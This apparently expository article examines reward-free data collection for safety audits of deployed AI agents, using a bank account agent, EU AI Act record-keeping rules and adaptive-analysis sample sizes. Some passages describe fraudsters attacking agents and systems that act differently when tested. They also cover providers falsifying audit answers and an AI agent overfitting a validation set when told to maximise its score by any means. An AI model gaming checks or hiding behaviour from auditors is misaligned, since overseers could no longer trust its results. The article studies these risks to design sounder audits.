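# Reward-free data collection and the safety auditing of deployed systems under several criteria

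## Background: what an audit asks and what its data record

Reward-free data collection means gathering data about a system before anyone has specified which outcomes count as good or bad. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence, where researchers usually call it reward-free exploration. It is relevant to safety auditing because auditors may have to apply criteria that were chosen after the data were collected. For example, a regulator may have last year's records of a deployed AI system and a list of harms that a committee agreed on last month, but no easy way to run the system again. Whether the regulator can use the old records to assess those harms depends on exactly what it wants to know.

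### An account agent and its records

One example of a deployed system is a software agent that runs on a large language model and answers a bank's customers in chat. It can look up an account, run an identity check, change an address or a PIN, and hand the customer over to a human employee. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, which customers of the digital bank Nubank already use to manage their cards in Brazil. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated bank for testing these agents, where the agent has to find the right rule among roughly 700 internal documents before it acts on an account.

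The *state* is the whole situation at one moment: the contents of the account database and what has passed between agent and customer so far. An *action* is one thing the agent does, either sending a message or using a tool. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) formally defines both for a telephone company's support agent. Its state combines the agent's and customer's databases with a log of every event in the conversation, and each action produces a new state and an observation for one of the parties. The agent never sees the whole state. For example, it learns that the customer's phone is in airplane mode only if the customer looks and reports back.

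The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen, possibly with some randomness. (A bank's written policies are different: they are company rules, which an agent may follow or break.) A deployed agent's policy is fixed as long as nobody is changing the agent. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states and actions in one run, which here is one conversation.

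A *criterion* is a rule that gives each trajectory a score, for example 1 if the agent changed an account without verifying the caller and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a policy under a criterion is the average score of its trajectories. If the criterion gives 1 when a harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the value is the probability of that harm in a conversation.

Recording and scoring are separate jobs, and people already treat them that way in practice. Alcobaça and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations from each of four versions of Nubank's card delivery agent and had another language model mark each conversation pass or fail on five criteria, including whether the agent verified the customer's input and kept its replies short. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that work on company customer records, reports outcome, sequence of actions, rule compliance and running cost separately.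 When Nubank's engineers add a new evaluator later, they must also run it on the baseline conversations, which in this case are simulated.

### From visits to scores

In reinforcement learning, a criterion is usually a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action. These numbers are added up over the run. Such additive criteria have a convenient property, which a simplified version of the account agent illustrates.

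Suppose a conversation has three steps and three possible states: the caller is unverified, the caller is verified, or the conversation is closed. Every caller starts unverified. When the caller is unverified, the agent runs an identity check nine times in ten and makes the requested change anyway one time in ten. Two thirds of checks succeed, and the rest leave the caller unverified. When the caller is verified, the agent makes the change three times in four and otherwise refers the case to a human. A change or a referral closes the conversation.

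Out of 1,000 conversations, 900 open with a check and 100 with an unauthorised change. At the second step, 600 callers are verified, 300 are still unverified and 100 conversations are closed. Continuing this calculation for the remaining steps gives the *occupancy measure*, which is how often on average the policy visits each state and action at each step.

| State and action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
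|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified, check identity | 0.900 | 0.270 | 0.081 | 1.251 |
| Unverified, change account | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.139 |
| Verified, change account | 0 | 0.450 | 0.135 | 0.585 |
| Verified, refer to a human | 0 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| Closed, no action | 0 | 0.100 | 0.730 | 0.830 |

The columns for the three steps each add up to 1, since every conversation is somewhere at every step. Write dₕ(s, a) for the entry at step h, state s and action a, and rₕ(s, a) for the reward that the criterion attaches to it. The value is then

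V = Σ dₕ(s, a) × rₕ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

Ridel and Cohen (2026) state this identity in the preliminaries of *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*. It holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average reward at one step is the sum of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability.

The criterion for unauthorised changes is 1 on the second row and 0 everywhere else, so its value is 0.139, meaning that about 14 per cent of conversations end in that harm. If the regulator decides a year later that repeated identity checks burden customers, it can count every check after the first step, which gives 0.270 + 0.081 = 0.351 per conversation. If it instead assigns ten points to an unauthorised change and one to a referral, the value is 1.390 + 0.195 = 1.585. Neither calculation requires another conversation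 with the agent, because once the occupancies are known, any additive criterion on these states and actions can be computed by multiplying and adding.

Separating a policy's effects on its environment from the reward is older than reward-free exploration. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which extends earlier work by Dayan, describes how a learning system can store those effects separately, so that changing the reward does not alter what it has stored.

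Some natural criteria are not additive. The share of account changes that were unauthorised, for example, is 0.139 / 0.724, or 19 per cent. This is a ratio of two values, not an average score per conversation, but it can still be computed from the table. A limit on the gap between two customer groups' refusal rates is also not additive, but it can be checked from the table if the state includes the group. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) covers a family of objectives that are convex functions of the occupancy instead of weighted sums of it.

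Occupancies are not enough to check criteria that depend on the order of events. Suppose that in 100 conversations out of 1,000 the agent reveals a recovery code, and that in 100 it later accepts a recovery code as proof of identity. If these are the same 100 conversations, the agent has given out the code needed to pass its own identity check 100 times. If they are different conversations, it may never have done so, yet the occupancies are identical. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), which tests banking agents against fraudulent callers, has a judge read the entire conversation because a request that is harmless after a clean history can be unsafe after a failed attempt or an admission.

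The standard remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. One extra marker, "code revealed earlier", makes the recovery-code criterion additive. In the formulation of Barres and colleagues, the state contains the full log, so any score for a whole conversation becomes a reward given at the last step. But almost every conversation then ends in a different state, so a table of occupancies no longer condenses the data, and the auditor has to score the conversations one by one and take the average. This is workable for a fixed agent with good records, but much harder for anyone who has to search among policies.

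### Ordinary use and the worst case

An auditor might want to know how often the account agent makes unauthorised changes for the people who actually write to it. Here the system is the policy, and the customers and the bank's databases are its environment. The auditor's task is *evaluation*, which means estimating the value of one given policy without optimising anything. The table is an evaluation of this kind.

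The auditor might instead want to know the worst that someone could make the agent do. Now the auditor chooses the inputs, and the agent becomes part of the environment, with its replies as the environment's responses. The policy is the caller's rule for what to write next, given the conversation so far. If a "harm" reward gives 1 for every unauthorised change, the best policy is the most effective attack. Finding it is a *control* problem, because it requires searching for the best policy rather than evaluating a given one.

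Engineers who test aircraft and cars have long both estimated how often a system fails and searched for ways to make it fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the probability of failure as the average of a score that is 1 when a run violates a safety property and 0 otherwise. It distinguishes estimating this probability from falsification, in which an adversary picks disturbances until the system fails. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the adversary is a reinforcement learner whose actions are disturbances such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. The simulator includes the system under test, and its state combines the system's internal state with that of the surroundings. The team used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance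 system, to find the most likely paths to a near mid-air collision.

They looked for the *most likely* failure, because almost any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment, and a list of such freak accidents isn't useful. This approach makes sense for weather and traffic, but less sense for a fraudster, who picks words because they work, however rarely honest customers use them. The harm reward is a better fit for hostile callers.

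The two questions can have very different answers for the same agent. In the three-state example, ordinary callers get an unauthorised change in 13.9 per cent of conversations. A caller who deliberately fails every identity check stays unverified throughout and has three chances to benefit from the agent's one-in-ten lapse, so this caller succeeds in 27.1 per cent of conversations (0.100 + 0.090 + 0.081). An auditor could calculate that figure from the ordinary records, since they show how the agent treats callers who have failed a check. But if pleading an emergency raises the chance of a lapse to four in ten at every step, a caller who also pleads succeeds in 78.4 per cent of conversations, and an auditor could discover this only from conversations that contain such pleas.

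Tests of banking agents divide along a similar line. Shi and colleagues measure how well an agent serves legitimate customers, while Pai and Xian test an agent against fraudulent callers in the same simulated bank. Even the second kind of test does not establish the worst case. A success rate over attacks written in advance is still an evaluation, with hostile customers in place of ordinary ones, and the most damaging of those attacks gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

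### Where the idea comes from

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its present form. Their procedure has two phases. In the first, a learner acts in an unknown environment and records states and actions without a reward function. In the second, it is given a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task difficult, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the recorded data alone. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, including ones chosen after the data are collected. The motive was to spare engineers who revise a reward function by trial and error from having to collect new data at each revision, not to support audits.

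*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey dated October 2025 and public since March 2026, lists three uses for reward-free exploration: robots that must learn many tasks, clinical trials reanalysed for new endpoints, and safety auditing. Its one sentence on auditing describes a regulator who may have to judge a deployed system by several safety criteria after data collection is over. Taken literally, this is evaluation, because the regulator wants to score a fixed system. Steier then describes a procedure that produces near-optimal policies, which is control. The regulator's task therefore requires less than the theory provides, and the part of an audit that does correspond to the theory is the search for worst cases.

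### What ε and δ promise

Any answer drawn from a finite number of conversations can be inaccurate, so the theory uses two tolerances. The first, ε, is the largest error the auditor will accept, in the units of the score. The second, δ, is the accepted probability that the error exceeds ε because the sample is unrepresentative. It does not measure how often the agent misbehaves. The *sample complexity* of a question is the number of trajectories needed to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

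The meaning of ε depends on the question. For evaluation, Russo and Pacchiano's *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all the listed policies and rewards are simultaneously within ε of the truth. For control, Steier requires that the policy found be within ε of the best one. In a worst-case audit with ε = 0.05, if the attack found has a true success rate of 25 per cent, then no attack available to the auditor's caller succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time, barring the δ chance of a bad sample.

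In the simplest case, with one fixed agent and one 0-or-1 criterion, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires 4,612 independent conversations for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. Halving ε to 0.01 raises this to 18,445, four times as many, while cutting δ to a tenth, 0.005, raises it only to 7,490. Greater precision therefore takes many more extra conversations than greater confidence. An ε of 0.02 is also too coarse for a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, since an estimate of zero would satisfy it. For harms that rare, auditors can instead use the rule of thumb that about 3,000 independent conversations without a single case give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

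## The argument for collecting data before the criteria are fixed

An auditor who needs thousands of conversations for each reliable answer has good reason to settle the question first and collect the data second. Papers on reward-free exploration usually justify the opposite order in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When people gather data about a system, some of the criteria by which others will judge it are still unknown or unsettled.
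2. There will be several criteria, and they will change.
3. Going back for new data will be costly or impossible, because the operator has updated the system or the event is past.
4. Data gathered to serve one criterion can be thin in the places that matter for another.

Therefore, someone should gather some data without committing to a criterion.

None of these premises holds for every system. They justify more or less broad collection depending on where they hold and on the cost of the data, which the list omits.

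### Systems that run before their rules are ready

European law offers a current example of systems being deployed before their criteria are in place. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or scoring loan applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A bank's credit-scoring model is in this class, but the account agent, which changes addresses and PINs, probably isn't. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. Six days before the first of those dates, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

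The duties had been in the Act since 2024, but they were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to meet them were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The Act requires, for example, that high-risk systems reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Until a standard or a court makes that more precise, nobody can turn it into a rule for scoring a loan decision. Meanwhile, banks continue to make loan decisions and produce records of them.

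However, this timetable supports the first premise less than it seems to. Under the European Union's amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The new rules may therefore never apply to an existing credit-scoring model. If its design does change significantly, the rules will apply, but the old records will describe the previous version.

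The Act's bans have no such exemption. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Omnibus added the AI Act's explicit ban on systems that generate such images without consent, and that ban has applied only since 2 December 2026.

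Part of that criterion is still open. The provider of a system that isn't intended to produce such images breaks the ban if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. What counts as adequate changes with the state of the art. Whether an outcome is reproducible depends on how often attempts succeed. An auditor would therefore need records of refused requests as well as the offending images, but a file of complaints contains only the images.

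WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to obtain access, for evaluation, to general-purpose models such as the language model inside the account agent, and to fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a trade association's complaint that the first autonomous intrusion by an AI system happened days before the power to fine took effect. However, this is a case of late enforcement, since the obligations on model providers had already applied for a year.

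### Fixing the baseline after collection

Some definitions of auditing seem to rule out choosing the criteria after the data are collected. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) states that auditing by definition requires a predefined baseline. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as an evaluation that typically assesses compliance with predefined standards.

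But a baseline set before the judgment can still be set after the data are collected. Verma and colleagues describe auditing as comparing an entity's "past or present behavior" with a standard, and past behaviour may well predate the standard. An auditor can meet the requirement by writing down and dating the criterion before opening the records.

Clinical trials show why that order matters. Investigators choose a primary endpoint, such as death within a year, and enrol enough patients to detect an effect on it, but they also record much else. Steier compares safety audits to trials in which researchers reanalyse the data for outcomes that nobody specified at the design stage. Steier calls these outcomes secondary endpoints, but trial protocols normally name those in advance, so "post hoc" would be more exact. The reanalysis can work because the investigators assigned treatments at random,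 which makes the groups comparable on any recorded outcome.

Using one trial to study many outcomes can also mislead. A trial large enough to measure deaths may be far too small to detect a rare side effect. And if researchers test twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one shows an effect by luck alone is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A researcher who picks the outcome after seeing the results can pick one that arose by luck. For the same reason, an auditor who reads the transcripts and then writes a criterion to fit the worst of them has a much weaker finding than one who wrote the criterion first.

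The comparison with trials is limited because customers don't write to a bank at random times or reach a random version of its agent. Ordinary records are therefore poor evidence that one version is safer than another. They are better suited to measuring how often a version caused a particular harm to the customers it served.

### One record, several verdicts

The second premise is that there are several criteria and that they change. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount the dispute over it in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different standard, calibration,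 under which a given rating should mean the same risk of reoffending in every group.

Both sides can be right about the same data. The following invented figures show how.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 420 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
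| Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |

A high rating means a 70 per cent risk of reoffending in both groups and a low rating means 20 per cent, so the tool passes the calibration test. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. This happens because half of group A reoffends, compared with only 30 per cent of group B.

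The records already contained each person's race, rating and later offences, so researchers could measure how the tool performed under either standard without rating new defendants. Neither these records nor any further data could determine which standard should count. Vadlamani and colleagues think safety is in a worse state than fairness in this respect, because much safety research still relies on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

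Reinforcement learning theorists have studied safety criteria that change between data collection and use. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) considers a learner that explores without a reward while obeying one safety constraint. The learner then receives an arbitrary reward and a new constraint, and must find a policy that does nearly as well as possible within the new limit without collecting more data. The first constraint is needed because exploration can itself do damage. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding violations, so the paper assumes that it starts with a policy already verified as safe.

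### Whether an auditor can go back

The third premise at first seems weak for software. Researchers cannot repeat a trial on the same patients as if they had never been treated, but a bank that has archived an old version of its agent, with its instructions, tools and a copy of the database, can restart it and send it new requests. The European Union has also given the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, the power to order operators to provide access to the systems it supervises. If the criterion concerns how an available agent responds to requests the auditor chooses, the auditor can wait until the criterion is fixed and then run the test.

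Archiving an agent doesn't preserve its customers' behaviour, though. The share of last March's customers who got an unauthorised change depends on who wrote to the bank that month and what they wrote. Simulated customers can replace the real ones only to the extent that they resemble them. This year's customers aren't a fresh sample of last year's either, because people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out. Some systems also keep learning after release, which the European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the AI Act's preamble, gives as one reason for compulsory monitoring.

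An operator also usually knows when an auditor has come back. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that machine learning systems could hide the same kind of deception. Records of ordinary use are better protected against such deception because the system produced them when nobody was testing it.

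So the premise is strong for questions about what happened to real people but, if someone has kept the system, weaker for questions about what the system can do.

### Data shaped by one question

Suppose the bank's auditor cares only about unauthorised changes. The auditor hires testers who deliberately fail every identity check, since in the three-state example such callers get unauthorised changes about twice as often as ordinary ones. After 10,000 of these conversations the auditor knows a great deal about lapses, but none of the conversations includes a verified caller. If next year's criterion is about verified callers whom the agent needlessly refers to a human, these conversations are useless for it, and collecting more of the same kind would not help. By contrast, in 1,000 ordinary conversations the agent would deal with a verified caller about 780 times.

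Steier makes the more general point that if a learner has not visited some state often enough, planning will fail for a reward function that places all its weight on that state.

Logging rules can leave similar gaps. Once the postponed duties apply, *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It covers events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

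For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the article also sets out a minimum record. It covers the times of use, the reference database, the people who verified the results, and the input data for searches that led to a match, but not for searches that found nothing. An operator that logs only the minimum could later examine false alarms, but would have little evidence if a regulator asked how often the system misses people on the list, or whether it misses some groups more than others.

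The monitoring duty in the European Commission's *Article 72* is broader, since providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as the system exists. But the stated aim is to check continuous compliance with the Act's requirements, so a harm outside them could go unrecorded. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the high-risk duties applies.

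Every record reflects some criterion, because someone has to decide what to write down, but the degree of commitment varies. A full transcript with every tool call and the agent's version leaves the auditor much freer to choose criteria later than a list of security alerts does. Many organisations keep neither, and Verma and colleagues list the lack of effective system logs among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI.

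### Keeping and reusing the records

Records can be checked against a later criterion only if they still exist when it is fixed. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, sets the same minimum for providers. Financial institutions keep these logs under financial services record-keeping rules instead.

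The European Union has given the AI Office five years from an infringement to act against the systems it supervises. If an operator keeps its logs for only six months, they could be deleted four and a half years before that period ends. The AI Office can order an operator to retain data, but it must do so before the data is gone.

Data protection law raises a more basic objection to keeping everything. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and forbids further processing incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. Organisations must also collect no more data than the purpose requires and keep them no longer than necessary. The Omnibus leaves these rules in place.

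A bank that keeps conversations to assess the safety of its agent has stated a purpose, even though its list of harms is still open. It therefore has a stronger case for keeping them than a bank that keeps every conversation in case someone thinks of a use for it, which is not a specified purpose. How broad a stated purpose can be is a legal question, and it can't be settled by showing that the data would be useful to later auditors.

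The rules are tighter for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a lets organisations process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An auditor who later applies a new fairness criterion may therefore have all the conversations but not the group labels needed to draw up a table like the one for COMPAS.

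Regulators also face limits on reusing evidence. The AI Office may use what it collects with its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. For AI systems built into very large platforms, the preamble to the Omnibus allows regulators to share evidence between AI Act and Digital Services Act cases only if the company agrees. The Commission would therefore need X's agreement to use evidence from its January investigation in a case under the new ban.

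Simulating customers avoids part of this problem, because the conversations need not contain anyone's personal data, but it doesn't help answer questions about what happened to real customers.

### Criteria the operator has not seen

Another advantage of a late criterion is that an operator cannot tune a system to it in advance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse what can go wrong when a regulator announces the criterion first. For example, a regulator might cap the average harm score of the posts that a platform recommends to children. If two wordings of the same hateful message score 0.9 and 0.1, the platform can recommend the lower-scoring one, which reduces its average without reducing the amount of hate that children see.

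Two studies of fairness audits support the same conclusion. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), an auditor compares a platform's answers with a set of models it considers credible for the task. If the platform knows this set, it can always answer the auditor using a model that is both credible and fair, whatever model it runs for its customers. The proof is short because it assumes that at least one such model exists.

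*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines how many answers a provider would have to falsify to pass an audit. The auditor compares the rates of favourable decisions in two groups and fails the provider if the gap is too large. Changing one answer in the smaller group shifts the gap by one divided by the size of that group. If the smaller group has 200 people, the true gap is 15 percentage points and the limit is 5, the provider needs to change only 20 answers. The paper proposes a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the auditor's questions.

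These studies are only indirect evidence for late criteria. In them, the auditor needs to hide a prior or a set of test questions, and none examines an operator who will be audited against a criterion that doesn't exist yet. In practice, operators can also guess the criterion, as any bank expects to be asked about identity checks. A criterion also surprises the operator only once, because after the first audit the operator can tune the next version to it.

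An operator that holds its own records might even alter them once it knows the criterion. One technical defence is IMMACULATE, a system described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, which ties a model's stream of responses to a chain of digital fingerprints and proves that a random sample of them was computed correctly. If the auditor holds the final fingerprint, it can detect later changes to the records.

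Burnat and Davidson propose a repair against gaming that works even when the regulator publishes everything. The regulator groups wordings with the same meaning and gives every wording the highest score in its group, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them. In one of their synthetic examples, every harmful group has a top score of at least 0.85. The average score must then be at least 0.85 times the share of harmful recommendations, so capping the average at 0.20 guarantees that this share is at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5 per cent. Under the original scores, where the lowest harmful wording scores 0.10, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The repair doesn't cover wordings that the regulator has not grouped.

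Operators may reasonably object that they cannot follow rules they haven't been told about. This objection is strong against fines but much weaker against learning from the records. A regulator that applies a new criterion to old conversations can warn the affected customers or set conditions for the next version without punishing anyone for past conduct.

The surprise that prevents tuning would also make a penalty unfair. One partial solution is to announce the harm early but keep the measurement secret. The bank would know that its agent must not change accounts for unverified callers, but not which conversations the auditor will sample or how the auditor will detect a violation.

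### Why targeted tests are still needed

If the criterion is already known, exploring for that criterion alone takes less data. Steier estimates that exploring for every possible reward at once takes less data than exploring for each reward separately only when there are roughly as many rewards as states. For the three-state agent, that would mean about three criteria. But if the state includes the whole conversation so far, almost every conversation ends in a different state, and no regulator will ever have that many criteria. By this estimate, exploring a real account agent for every possible reward would always take more data than exploring for each of the regulator's criteria separately.

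The argument for collecting data early is strongest when the agent is already running. Its conversations take place whether or not anyone records them, so the extra cost is mostly storage and legal compliance. The argument supports keeping complete transcripts of ordinary use, marked with the date and the version of the agent, for as long as the law allows. It may also support a modest number of exploratory conversations that testers choose for their variety, though each of those costs money, and some could do harm on a live system.

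This argument doesn't support dropping targeted tests. If honest customers rarely plead an emergency, even a large archive of ordinary conversations will contain too few examples to show how well the plea works for a fraudster. A regulator worried about this kind of fraud now should pay testers to attempt it. It should also keep the full transcripts, since next year's criterion may concern something else the agent did in those tests.

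## Three ways a criterion can come late

There are three senses in which an auditor may choose a criterion after data collection, and confusing them can lead the auditor to underestimate the data needed by a factor of more than a hundred.

In the *multi-reward* setting, the auditor lists the criteria before collecting data and applies them afterward. For example, the bank's auditor may start with a list of ten questions about identity checks and referrals, and use it to decide what to record and which callers to simulate.

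In the *reward-agnostic* setting, nobody has the list during collection, and the data doesn't influence the people who later write it. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines this case by requiring reward functions "generated independently from the data samples". Ridel and Cohen instead require that the reward come from a predetermined class of limited size. The people writing the list may still use what they know about the system. For example, a committee may know that agents at other banks have revealed recovery codes and write a criterion about that, as long as the chance features of this particular sample don't affect its choice.

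In the *reward-free* setting, one dataset must serve every possible criterion, including any that someone chooses after studying the data. Jin and colleagues' guarantee allows each reward function to depend on the data and on the results for earlier reward functions. An auditor who reads the records before deciding what to count needs a guarantee this strong, unless they take further precautions.

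### What each extra criterion costs

The earlier figure of 18,445 conversations for one fixed agent and one 0-or-1 criterion came from Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent conversations, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

With M criteria, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the M separate chances, which is 2Me^(−2nε²). This step is called the union bound. It works even though the same conversations serve every criterion, because adding up the chances can only overstate the total. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for n gives

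n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| Criteria the estimate must cover | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 18,400 |
| 100 | about 41,500 |
| 10,000 | about 64,500 |
| Any subset of 1,000 kinds of conversation | about 3.5 million |

Because M appears inside a logarithm, testing a hundred times as many criteria requires only about 23,000 more conversations. The formula is the same for multi-reward and reward-agnostic criteria, since it doesn't matter when the committee wrote its list as long as the data didn't influence the list. An early list does let the auditor aim the collection at its criteria.

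### Why looking first costs so much more

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a criterion chosen without using the sample. If the auditor uses the sample to pick the criterion, the inequality no longer applies to that criterion on its own.

Suppose the auditor sorts every conversation into one of 1,000 kinds by what the customer asked for, which tools the agent used and how the conversation ended. A criterion is any set of kinds that the auditor declares harmful. Suppose all the kinds are equally likely. In 18,445 conversations, each kind turns up about 18 times on average, but by chance some turn up ten times and others thirty.

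If the auditor now declares the 500 most frequent kinds in the sample harmful, they will make up about 59 per cent of it, though their true share is 50 per cent. The sample was large enough to estimate the share of any one set chosen in advance to within a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. This estimate is about nine points too high because the auditor chose the set after seeing the sample, and so picked kinds that were overrepresented by chance.

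To rule this out, the auditor needs estimates that are accurate for every possible set at once. Each of the 1,000 kinds is either in the set or out of it, so there are M = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, and the formula gives about 3.5 million conversations. Each yes-or-no decision the auditor leaves until after inspection doubles M, which adds ln 2 / (2ε²), or 3,466 conversations.

The union bound is only somewhat pessimistic. Even with 1.6 million conversations, declaring the 500 most frequent kinds harmful would give an answer about one point too high on average.

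If the auditor works with full transcripts without sorting them into kinds, no amount of data is enough to allow a completely free choice of criterion. A criterion that lists the exact transcripts in the archive scores 100 per cent on the archive and almost zero on next month's conversations. Reward-free guarantees therefore need some limit on the number of distinct cases. In exploration that limit is the number of states, and Li and colleagues' reward-free bound is larger than their reward-agnostic bound by that factor.

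Many late choices are much narrower than "any subset". Suppose the criterion is "more than k identity checks in one conversation" and the auditor picks k after seeing the data. The same 18,445 conversations cover every possible k at once, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Or suppose the auditor writes a checklist of twenty yes-or-no items in advance, and after seeing the data picks three and defines the harm as all three occurring together. There are 1,140 such combinations, and covering them all takes about 53,600 conversations.

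*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) states the general principle that if a sample is large enough to give accurate answers for every function in a class, it makes no difference whether the analyst picks from that class before or after seeing the data. The sample size needed depends on how many criteria the auditor could have ended up with and how similar they are.

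### A rule written after reading the incident logs

Suppose a regulator reads a file of 60 incidents from the bank's archive and writes a rule that the agent must not change a customer's PIN after changing their phone number in the same conversation. The regulator then wants to know how often the agent breaks this rule.

If the regulator measures this on the same archive, the criterion depends on the data and needs the reward-free guarantee. The incidents that suggested the rule may have been unusually common in those months by chance, in which case the estimate will be too high. Deleting the 60 incidents from the archive would understate the harm, because the remaining conversations are the ones nobody complained about.

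If the incidents happened between January and March and the regulator scores conversations from April to June, the case is reward-agnostic. Chance variation in the second sample did not influence the rule, so about 18,400 conversations are enough. But the result describes only April to June, and the regulator may have wanted to know about the earlier months.

A regulator may also see only a summary. Suppose the bank publishes the rate of unauthorised changes in its archive, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, and a committee writes a new criterion in response. The published rate can take 1,001 values. If it is the committee's only information about the archive, it could have led to at most 1,001 different criteria, and about 53,000 conversations are enough for all of them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove more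 generally that if k bits can describe everything the analyst has learned from the data, the chance of a misleading answer rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

The same reasoning gives some protection to a short rule, even if its author has read every log. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the union bound to every message that fits within a length limit set in advance. For a rule of at most 20 words from a vocabulary of 5,000, their method would require about 870,000 conversations. This figure is pessimistic because the bound counts every string of 20 words, most of which aren't rules.

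The bound holds only if the meaning of the rule's words is also independent of the data. If the regulator's staff have seen the logs and decide case by case what counts as a "change", the written rule is only part of the criterion.

Bertran and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to check for this. An AI agent repeatedly adjusted machine learning models to improve their scores on a validation set (data kept aside for comparing models). A second agent that had never seen the validation set then tried to rebuild each improved model from a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model scored within 5 per cent of the improved one, or beat it.

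The researchers then gave the first agent direct access to the validation examples and told it to maximise its score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, it scored more than 10 per cent better on the validation examples than on data it hadn't seen. Rebuilding from a 128-token summary failed in all 38, and in only 6 of the other 64. A regulator could similarly give the written rule to scorers who haven't read the logs and check whether they reach the same verdicts. This is only an analogy, since the experiments concerned model building, not audit rules.

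### Holding part of the data back

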